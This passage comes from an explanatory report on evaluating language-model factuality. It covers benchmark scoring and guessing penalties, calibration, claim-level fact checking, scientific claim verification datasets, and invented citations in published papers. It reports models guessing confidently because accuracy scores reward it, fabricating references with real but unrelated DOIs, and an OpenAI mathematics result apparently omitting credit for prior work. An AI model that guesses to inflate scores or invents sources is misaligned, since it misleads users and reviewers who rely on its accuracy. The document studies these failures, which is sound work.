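| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 51.3 |

The average doesn't show differences that matter to users. Claude 4.5 Opus scores poorly when it answers from memory but comes within five points of GPT-5 when both can search. Gemini 3 Pro has the best average, but its predecessor stuck to the supplied document more reliably.

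The columns are not comparable, because Google chose the questions for each part separately and removed easy ones in different ways. Scores of 83.8% on search and 46.1% on images therefore do not show that models are better at search than at interpreting images. The tables for recall, search and images also do not separate science from other subjects. Google makes both the test and the model that leads it, although anyone can inspect the public portion of the questions.

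### Why accuracy rewards guessing

On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave some credit, but under its marking guide a fairly good answer with false details could still score higher than "I don't know".

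A model can be more accurate than another and still give more wrong answers if it declines fewer questions. On FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%. So o3 answered about 41% of the questions incorrectly, compared with about 31% for GPT-5.

Developers use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to release, so benchmarks that reward guessing encourage them to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues doubt that special tests for hallucination can change this while the best-known benchmarks still reward guesses. They want those benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, as the SAT and several Indian entrance exams do or once did.

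The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1 - p)\,k$$

This is greater than zero, and answering is therefore better than declining, when

$$p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets k/(1 + k) equal to t and solves for k:

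$$k = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), is 1 point for t = 0.5, as in the Omniscience Index, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At t = 0.75, a model that is exactly 75% sure gains an average of 0.75 points from being right and loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 from being wrong, so it gains nothing on average by answering.

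Two imaginary models take the same test of 100 questions. Model A answers them all and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 40.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | A |
| F1 score | 60.0 | 62.5 | B, narrowly |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 40 | B |
| Right minus three times wrong | −60 | 20 | B |
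| Wrong answers as a share of all non-correct responses | 100% | 20% | B |

A has 10 more right answers than B and 30 more wrong ones. A is therefore more useful only if a wrong answer does less than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for someone trying to recall a name, but a wrong drug dose does far more harm than that.

The last row of the table is the hallucination rate, which Jackson and colleagues report alongside the index. A model can have a low rate even if most of its answers are wrong. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It often declined to answer, but it gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%. That is about 22% of all the questions, more than it answered correctly.

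The F1 score still often rewards guessing. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, attempting it adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score if p is greater than half the current F1. A model with a score of 55.6 on SimpleQA Verified can therefore raise its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than about 28% sure. For a model with a score of 20, the threshold is only 10%, so weaker models benefit from guessing at lower levels of confidence.

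Two real models resemble A and B. On 1 November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46 on AA-Omniscience, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable got more questions right, though possibly by guessing more. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

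### How researchers measure calibration

Penalised scores show whether a model declines at sensible times. Measuring calibration requires more information, because the evaluator has to know how confident the model was in each answer. One way is to ask for a percentage with every answer, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

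$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\left|\,\text{share right in } g - \text{average confidence in } g\,\right|$$

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and n is the total. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence to 40 answers, of which 24 are right. Its confidence is 15 points too high in the larger group and matches its accuracy in the smaller one. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 points.

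Good calibration does not prove knowledge, so researchers also measure whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that assigns confidence at random scores 0.5, and one that is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones scores 1.

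Most people who use a language model never see a percentage for its confidence, so they have to judge it from the wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how much that wording reveals. Models used a hedge such as "probably" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and answers without a hedge were still wrong 40.2% of the time. The wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56 (chance is 0.5).

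Models were no more careful with questions that left out essential information. *Wrong with Confidence* includes prompts with a missing referent, so a model must assume what the question is about. Models stated their assumption or pointed out the missing context in only 27 of 471 attempted answers. Answering this way would also be a problem in science, where questions often leave out conditions such as pressure.

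Kalai and colleagues suggest a test of whether a model withholds answers when it is unsure, which they call behavioural calibration. The model does not have to state its confidence as a percentage. The evaluator puts a confidence threshold t and the matching penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, then repeats the test with different thresholds. As t rises, a well-calibrated model should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right. If a model is told to answer only when it is more than 90% sure and 30% of its answers are still wrong, it is overconfident, regardless of its tone.

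### Do penalties make models too cautious?

Penalties for wrong answers can favor a model that never answers. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero on AA-Omniscience, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025.

Jackson and colleagues reply that no real model behaved like this. The lowest attempt rate was 42% of the questions, and the next lowest was 65%. They also suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. A model that answers every question and gets half of them right would then score 25 instead of zero, and the program that always declines would still score zero.

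The problem is less pressing now that the leading models score far above zero. Extreme caution also does not put a model at the top. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 4%, but its index was not among the three highest. Given that ranking, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The objection does apply to the hallucination rate when it is quoted alone. A model can reach a rate of zero by declining every question, and the rate alone would not show this. In Artificial Analysis' results from about September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but this very small model did not appear among the leaders for accuracy or for the index. It may be very good at declining questions it would get wrong, but a researcher would get few answers from it.

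Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has told models taking SimpleQA Verified that the test is a guessing game and that wrong answers carry no penalty. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so the difference in their accuracy mostly reflected how willing each was to guess. Among the models Epoch AI retested with the instruction, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

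This is a sensible way to measure how much a model knows, but by design, it does not measure whether the model can tell when it does not know. The second ability matters more for scientific writing, because someone who asks a model for a literature review will not want it to guess.

Running a test twice, once allowing the model to decline questions and once requiring it to answer, would show whether it is too cautious. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a model declines 200 questions that it is then required to answer. If it gets 120 right and 80 wrong, it gave up 40 points by declining and was too cautious. If it gets 40 right and 160 wrong, declining saved it 120 points.

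No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A chemist who wants ideas for an experiment can tolerate more errors than one who needs to know whether two reagents explode when mixed. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but argue that a test is fair as long as it states the threshold in advance. If evaluators also published how many answers were right, partially right, wrong or declined, readers could apply the penalty that fits their own work.

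## How is a page of scientific prose checked claim by claim?

Researchers check a page of prose by splitting it into atomic claims, looking for evidence on each one, and counting how many the evidence supports. On biographies, the better methods match human judgments more than 80% of the time. Scientific prose is harder to check because the evidence for a claim may sit in a table, differ between studies, or follow from a calculation that no source contains.

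### Why a long text needs its own method

A question-and-answer benchmark marks one short answer at a time. A page contains many claims, so it can easily include an error even if the model makes few of them. If each of 20 claims has a 98% chance of being true, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

About one page in three would therefore contain a mistake.

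The assumption that errors are independent is roughly right within a page. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies and looked for runs of errors. After a false claim, the next claim was slightly more likely to be false (a correlation of about 0.1), but they found no clear effect beyond that. When they replaced the opening sentence with a false one, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before.

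Their calculation compares each claim with the average for its own text, so it can't show whether some pages are much worse than others. Pages probably differ, since models make more errors on rare topics. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer pages, and less than a third of pages would contain any.

Longer texts were also less accurate per claim. When GPT-4o described subjects such as the Hendra virus, the share of supported claims fell from 98.1% in texts of about 100 words to 96.9% in texts of about 500. At 96.9%, 20 claims have a 47% chance of including an error. Zhao and colleagues think the model runs out of facts it can state reliably, because its accuracy fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it covered several.

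Marking a whole page as true or false would not distinguish a page with one wrong date from a page that is entirely wrong. Even a sentence is often too large to judge as a whole. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

### From a page to a score

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into atomic facts, people corrected the list, and other people checked each fact against English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over its biographies and excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, scored 72%.

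Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the check. Their system retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether they show each claim to be true or false. Finding the right passage was harder than judging the claim from it. In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts, 70% arose because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence, and only one occurred when the model had the right passage without distracting text.

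The team also tried the method on science, but only on ten ChatGPT summaries of papers about language processing. The researchers themselves found 66% of the facts supported, while the automatic version of the method gave 74%.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, then drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. By default it runs five searches for each remaining claim. Searching helps when a fact isn't on the page about the main subject. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty may mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Wikipedia includes this fact on its page about the film but not on its page about Flaherty.

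Zhao and colleagues asked three people to check 786 claims from biographies, using anything on the internet. SAFE agreed with the majority 84% of the time and FActScore 70%. SAFE took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents per text. Zhao and colleagues' method, which searches Google only when Wikipedia does not support a claim, agreed with the majority 89% of the time at about a seventh of SAFE's cost, but they designed both the method and the comparison.

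FActScore and SAFE try to check nearly every statement, including those that nobody could verify. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, ignoring opinions, advice and comparisons such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape". The extracting model also reads up to three sentences before the current one and one after, to work out what words like "it" refer to. The program then enters each claim into Google, and a language model judges the claim from the titles and short excerpts of up to ten results.

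Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. SAFE had extracted claims such as "Longwood House is a place" and "3.2 is a number", which are almost impossible to get wrong and so raise a text's score without making it more informative. In scientific writing, however, VeriScore's filter may discard an exaggeration such as "a revolutionary treatment" as opinion, in which case the exaggeration doesn't lower the score.

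| Method | Claims it checks | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | All relevant claims | Wikipedia | Share supported |
| SAFE | All relevant claims, rewritten to stand alone | Several Google searches per claim | F1@K |
| VeriScore | Verifiable claims only | Titles and excerpts from one Google search per claim | F1@K |

An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims using only the search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted nine, and were inconclusive for the other 135, nearly always because they did not mention part of the claim. VeriScore counts the last two groups, 144 claims in total, as unsupported, so the search results contradicted only 6% of the unsupported claims in this sample.

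Researchers still use VeriScore. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on it to make a faster checker, because VeriScore suits more kinds of text than the earlier methods. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 as the judge.

### How F1@K rewards longer answers

A model can raise its FActScore by writing less, since a text with one safe claim scores 100%. F1@K discourages this by combining precision, the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports, with a measure of whether the text contains enough supported claims. With C for the number of claims in the text and S for the number supported,

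$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

K is the number of supported claims a text needs for full recall, R. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers in a subject area. A text with no supported claims scores zero. When S is between 1 and K, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{C+K}$$

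Abu Ahmad and colleagues used K = 19 for paragraphs of about 200 words on scientific concepts. A text with 9 of its 12 claims supported then scores 18/31, or 0.58, while a text with only three claims, all supported, scores 6/22, or 0.27.

| Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 12 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
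| 19 of 25 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The text with six unsupported claims scores higher than the one with none, so the score would be a poor way to choose text for a patient leaflet. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours longer answers and that these are not always better.

The choice of K can change a score a great deal. Bang and colleagues cite results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Methods for calculating K also vary. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower than the median number of all claims if the answers contain unsupported ones. Because K depends on the models in the comparison, adding several models that write long answers can lower the other models' scores. Two F1@K scores are therefore comparable only if the evaluators used the same K.

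F1@K also cannot detect misleading omissions, because its recall counts supported claims without checking which ones they are.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a model writes the following sentence about an invented drug, and that a large trial found exactly these risks.

> In patients over 65, Drug X cut the two-year risk of a second stroke from 10% to 8%, so doctors would need to treat 50 such patients to prevent one stroke.

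A careless split produces three claims: Drug X cuts the risk of a second stroke, the two-year risk fell from 10% to 8%, and doctors would need to treat 50 patients to prevent one stroke. All three omit the age limit. If the drug doesn't help younger patients, the first claim is too broad, even though the model's sentence was correct.

The instructions that Min and colleagues gave their splitting model contain a similar mistake. One example sentence describes the astronaut Michael Collins as "back-up Command Module Pilot" for the Gemini 7 mission, but one of the facts listed under it omits "back-up", wrongly implying that he was a member of the crew.

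VeriScore instructs the model to keep all necessary modifiers, so it should preserve "in patients over 65". The resulting claims are longer and harder to verify. Claims from GPT-4's answers to general questions averaged 12 words, compared with seven for FActScore's claims from biographies. Song and colleagues found that long, complex claims were likely to be judged inconclusive. Splitting them further does not always help. If a paper claims that a drug prevents strokes because it lowers blood pressure, evidence that the drug does both does not establish that it prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure.

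Some claims cannot be understood from their own sentence alone. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,633 claims paired with tables and figures from research papers. To understand about a third of the claims, annotators needed more context, either the preceding sentences (330 claims) or the full paper (another 215).

Even if the splitter keeps the age limit, the search may return only the trial's abstract. Abstracts often give just the main result, which here might be a fall from 7% to 6% among patients of all ages. The figures for those over 65 could be in a table in the full paper. A judge that reads only the abstract will find no support for "10% to 8%", and one that also overlooks the age limit may even mark the claim as contradicted.

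The choice of evidence also affects whole evaluations. Abu Ahmad and colleagues scored the same scientific paragraphs with two tools. VeriScore checked claims against web search results, while *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, checked them against the full text of one survey paper per topic. The scores were only weakly correlated (0.22). VeriScore matched human verdicts on 69% of claims and OpenFActScore on 61%, but this comparison favours VeriScore because the annotators had relied mainly on its search results.

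Suppose a second trial of Drug X found no benefit in patients over 65. FActScore assumes that its sources do not conflict, which is reasonable for a birthplace in Wikipedia but not for a new treatment. VeriScore marks a claim as unsupported if any search result contradicts it, so the claim about Drug X fails if Google returns both trials and passes if it returns only the first. Either way, the reader does not learn that the trials disagree. Song and colleagues found conflicting results for only 2% of the claims they checked, but the claims in their sample came mostly from general questions. The share is presumably higher for treatments that several groups have tested.

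The figure of 50 patients comes from a calculation. Out of every 100 patients, ten would have a second stroke without the drug and eight with it, so treating 100 patients prevents two strokes:

$$\frac{1}{0.10 - 0.08} = 50$$

If the trial report does not include this number, no search will find it. A judge that looks for matching text will mark the claim as unsupported, even though the 50 follows from the two risks. The checker needs to recognise this and do the arithmetic.

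Counting claims separately can also exaggerate an error. If the model wrote 9% instead of 8% and used that figure to calculate that doctors must treat 100 patients, the pipeline would record two false claims for one mistake. The pipeline also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong year of approval.

If the pipeline checked the claims from the careless split against the abstract, it would probably mark the first as supported and reject the other two. The sentence would score 33%, although it reports the trial correctly.

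### Tests built from scientific papers

Researchers need claims with known verdicts to test how well a system judges scientific claims. Wadden and colleagues published an early collection, SciFact, in 2020. It covers medicine and uses only text. Abu Ahmad and colleagues note that SciFact and most similar work since rely on abstracts for evidence. A system could therefore do well on such a test without reading a results table.

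Newer collections use more of the paper. SciTab, from 2023, pairs claims with tables from computer science papers. According to *Table-Text Alignment* (2025), SciTab's supported claims are sentences from the papers, while an OpenAI model wrote the refuted ones and people checked them. Checking a claim in *SciVer* (2025) may require combining paragraphs, tables and charts. A second expert in the field marks the evidence for each claim, and a third settles any disagreement.

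*MuSciClaims* (2025) takes claims and figures from *Nature Physics*, *Cell* and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. Its annotators were graduate students who read figures well but knew little about the subjects, so the researchers told them to avoid changes that required more expertise. The collection therefore probably contains few errors that only a physicist or chemist would notice.

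| Collection | Claims | Evidence | How the researchers made refuted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTab (2023) | 1,224 | One table | Changed the claim |
| *SciVer* | 3,000 | Paragraphs, tables and charts | Changed the claim |
| *MuSciClaims* | 1,515 | One figure | Changed the claim |
| SciClaimEval (2026) | 1,633 | One table or figure | Changed the evidence |

Changing a claim to make it false can give the answer away. If many refuted claims contain an added "not", a model can learn to reject claims with "not" in them and ignore the table. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *SciClaimEval* by editing the evidence instead of the claims, for example by changing numbers in tables or swapping the labels in a chart's legend. Most claims therefore appear twice, once with supporting evidence and once without. The main score, pair accuracy, counts a claim only if the system gets both verdicts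 right, so random guessing earns 25%.

Ho and colleagues had graduate students and AI researchers judge 80 of the examples. Two people agreed on 87% of the examples with tables, and another two agreed on 91% of those with figures. On macro-F1, which gives the two verdicts equal weight, they averaged 88 for tables and 90 for figures. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, scored 82 and 75. Its pair accuracy was only 61%, which means it often gave the same verdict whether or not the evidence had changed.

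Fourteen teams then entered a competition on SciClaimEval, and the organisers reported the results in November 2026. Two teams reached a pair accuracy of 98.1% with systems that compared the two versions of the evidence and relied on the fact that only one supported the claim. The organisers had not prohibited this, but a reader checking a claim has only one version of the table. The best system that judged each version separately scored 73.8%. On the development set, without the comparison, one team reported 74.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 70.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while another team's more elaborate system reached 82.7%.

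These scores may be close to what the human annotators would have achieved. Neither paper gives a pair accuracy for people, but someone who judges 88% of single examples correctly, with independent errors, would get both verdicts right for about 77% of claims (0.88²). The same calculation predicts about 75% for the system that judged 86.5% of single examples correctly, fairly close to its actual score of 73.8%. The human sample was small, though, and specialists in each paper's field might have done better.

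That system, from the Japanese team TakasuLab, used Python code to check conditions that a program could verify. The same approach could confirm the figure of 50 patients in the sentence about Drug X if the system had first found the two risks.

A good score on these tests shows that a system can judge whether a claim matches a paper's own data, but not whether the claim is true. Ho and colleagues add that people can spot most of the mismatches in SciClaimEval fairly easily, and that nobody knows how common such mismatches are in real papers. Harder cases require specialist knowledge, a search through the cited papers, or a verdict between "supported" and "refuted".

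The tests also supply each system with the claim and the right table or figure. To check a page written by a language model, the system must extract the claims and find the evidence itself. If it did each of these steps correctly for 90% of claims, which is an optimistic guess, and then correctly judged 86.5% of the claims that passed both, it would complete all three steps for only about 70% of the claims.

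## How are citations and the strength of claims checked?

Software can check whether a cited work exists and whether the citation's details are correct, but it raises many false alarms. It usually takes a person who knows the subject to judge whether the work supports the claim and whether someone else had the idea first. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern invented references, the easiest failure to count. Overstated findings are harder to detect because every word of an overstatement may come from the source.

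### Galactica's citations from memory

Taylor and colleagues tested whether Galactica could cite papers without looking anything up. They gave it a phrase such as "In this paper we use ResNet method", followed by the marker that opens a citation, and counted how often it named the paper that had introduced the concept. In a harder test, they cut off passages from preprints just before a citation and asked for the original reference. They also gave both tasks to search programs that looked for papers matching the prompt's wording or meaning.

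| Test | Examples | Galactica | Best search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning concepts | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Citations in running text | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

Galactica did best on concepts from outside machine learning, but this doesn't show that it knew those fields better. The machine-learning list may have contained more obscure items, since the examples from other fields include the Breit–Wigner distribution, a standard formula in physics.

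These scores also do not show how many of the wrong answers were invented papers. In running text, a wrong answer could be a real and suitable paper that the author did not cite. A reader would treat that very differently from a paper that does not exist.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Each failure needs a different check, and these checks can go wrong in different ways. In the table, "DOI" means the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article.

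| Failure | Check | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | Search for the title in several databases | A real book or report that the databases do not cover |
| The details are wrong | Compare authors, year, journal and DOI with the publisher's record | A preprint and its journal version have different years |
| The work does not support the claim | Find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim | The evidence is in a table or appendix that the checker did not read |
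| The originator is missing | Search for earlier versions of the idea and ask specialists | The idea is so standard that nobody cites a source for it |

Checking only the title misses some bad references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors. The listed authors were prominent in the field, so the reference looked plausible.

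Abu Ahmad and colleagues' program would have accepted this citation. It looks up the DOI in CrossRef, a registry of publications, and compares the registered title with the cited one. If that fails, it searches for the title directly. It accepts the citation if the titles are at least 90% similar in either search. The program ignores authors, years and journals because these often differ between versions of a paper. This avoids false alarms but lets citations with wrong authors through.

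A working DOI is even weaker evidence that a reference is genuine than a matching title. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 references it had invented, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Someone who checked only that the link worked, without reading the article's title, would have thought the reference was genuine.

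### False alarms from reference checkers

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five automatic checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, including wrong details and invented works.

| Checker | Problems found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
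|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The checkers often misread references when extracting them from PDF files, and their databases did not cover every publication. Three documents are too few to rank the checkers reliably, but all five flagged more than a quarter of the sound references.

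False alarms matter more in ordinary papers, where bad references are much rarer than in this test. Suppose four of 1,000 references are bad. A checker with RefChecker's error rates would probably find all four, but it would also flag about 505 of the 996 sound ones, and an editor would have to check every flagged reference.

Large studies reduce this burden by checking several sources in turn. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched databases and then the general web, and reread any reference still unmatched in case the software had misread it. Their program flagged only 2,530 of 2.2 million references in published papers, but 16 people then needed about a month to establish that 1,791 of those were not invalid.

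### Do models that search invent fewer references?

Models that answer from memory often invent references. Xu and colleagues collected 375,440 references by asking 13 models for citations in 40 areas of computer science. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for the best model to 95% for the worst.

The rate of invented references also varies by topic. In the study of GPT-4o's DOIs, the model invented 35 of 176 references on mental health. The rate was 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have published far more on depression, so this is another example of models doing worse on rarer facts.

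Models with web search usually cite links, which need a different check. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested each cited page and, if it did not load, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. If there was no copy, they counted the link as invented. Across ten systems, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% of 641 links for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% of 11,309 links for the research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searches in many steps and writes long reports.

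Dead links can make this check misleading, since a page may have existed when the model's search engine indexed it. Publishers also block automated visitors, so Rao and colleagues left out pages that refused access, nearly all of which opened in an ordinary browser. They consider their rates lower bounds, but the archive has not saved every page, so some links they counted as invented may once have worked.

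The 14–95% and 3–13% ranges come from different models and tasks, and one counts references while the other counts links, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that search helps a great deal. Abu Ahmad and colleagues gave two models the same task. Perplexity's Sonar, which searches, scored 0.45 on their combined measure of valid references, while GPT-4o-mini, which does not, scored 0.26. These models also differ in other ways, so isolating the effect of search would require running one model on the same questions with search on and off.

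Models with search can still get citation details wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search, the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references. Overall, the models got 83.6% of individual details right, such as the year or the journal, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct.

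The errors were concentrated in some of the references. With about eight details per reference, only about 23% of references would have been entirely correct if the errors were independent (0.836⁸·² ≈ 0.23). The models often got the author, title and venue wrong together, which suggests they had substituted another paper. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, so the models apparently still relied heavily on memory.

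The models' references were more accurate after the models revised them against official records fetched by a separate program, with 78.3% entirely correct. A tool that tested links while GPT-5.1 was answering cut the share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6%. However, a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

### Invented references in published papers

Authors can remove invented references before they submit a paper, and reviewers can catch others. Several studies have measured how many remain.

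Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched large databases for the titles of all 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They then measured how far the share without a match had risen above its level before ChatGPT, which serves as an estimate of ordinary mistakes and database gaps. They did not try to identify which individual references were invented.

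By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology archive bioRxiv, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. In PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, it was 0.27%. Zhao and colleagues projected 146,932 invented references for all of 2025. Most of the affected papers contained only a few.

The method assumes that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. Zhao and colleagues support this assumption by showing that invented references were more common in fields where abstracts had more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Language models are therefore a likely cause of much of the rise, though the correlation doesn't identify who or what produced any particular reference.

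Review removed few invented references. Of the unmatched references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% remained in the journal versions. arXiv's moderators reject a disproportionate number of papers with invented references, and the rate among rejected manuscripts reached 2.2%. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past moderation.

A separate audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer fabricated references. According to Badalova and Mayr, it identified 4,046 in 2,810 biomedical papers, out of about 2.5 million from January 2023 to February 2026. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

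The two studies agree on the trend but differ on the rate of fabricated references. The audit checked about 39 references per paper and found an average of 1.4 fabricated ones in each affected paper, so its figure for 2025 corresponds to about one reference in 12,000. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is about one in 370, more than thirty times as high. Some of the difference is probably because the audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, which would miss fabricated references that have neither. The audit also removed false positives, whereas the estimate may include real works that became harder to match for some other reason. The true rate is probably between the two.

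Smaller studies have confirmed suspicious references by hand:

| Study | Papers examined | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from AI and security venues, 2020–2025 | 739 invalid references in 604 papers |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing-education research | 30 invented references in 14 papers |

Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 1.61% of the 2025 papers, compared with an average of 0.89% for 2020–2024. Most of that earlier period came before ChatGPT, so people evidently produced some of the invalid references without it. In *Testing Our Foundations*, only 30 of 464 candidates were clearly invented, all of them in the most recent papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

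Authors and reviewers could catch these references, but many do not look for them. In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers (94 valid responses), 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not inspect references thoroughly.

### Does the cited work support the claim?

A citation can give correct details for a real paper that doesn't support the claim. The checker has to open the paper, find the passage that deals with the claim, and confirm that it concerns the same people or materials and reports the effect in the same direction and with the same certainty. In First Proof, for example, ChatGPT misattributed a theorem to a paper, an error that only someone who read the paper could catch.

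Automatic checks usually give a language model the claim and the text of the source, and ask whether the source supports the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for medical answers in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* and found that about 30% of the statements by GPT-4o with web search had no support in the sources it cited. The figure may not hold for current models, since GPT-4o is old, but it shows why checking that links work is not enough.

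Besides missing evidence that is not in the abstract, an automatic checker may misclassify the purpose of a citation. If an author writes "Earlier work reached the opposite conclusion" and correctly cites a paper that contradicts the author's finding, the checker may reject the citation. A checker that looks for related words may also make the opposite mistake, accepting a paper that discusses the right drug and the right disease but did not test the drug on that disease.

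### Missing credit in OpenAI's mathematics

An invented reference credits a work that doesn't exist. Leaving out the originator denies them credit for their work, and checking the reference list won't reveal the omission because the check only covers references that are listed.

The ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced around the start of August 2026 led to a dispute of this kind. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints about two of them. One result improved the estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He accused the company of effectively plagiarising his research.

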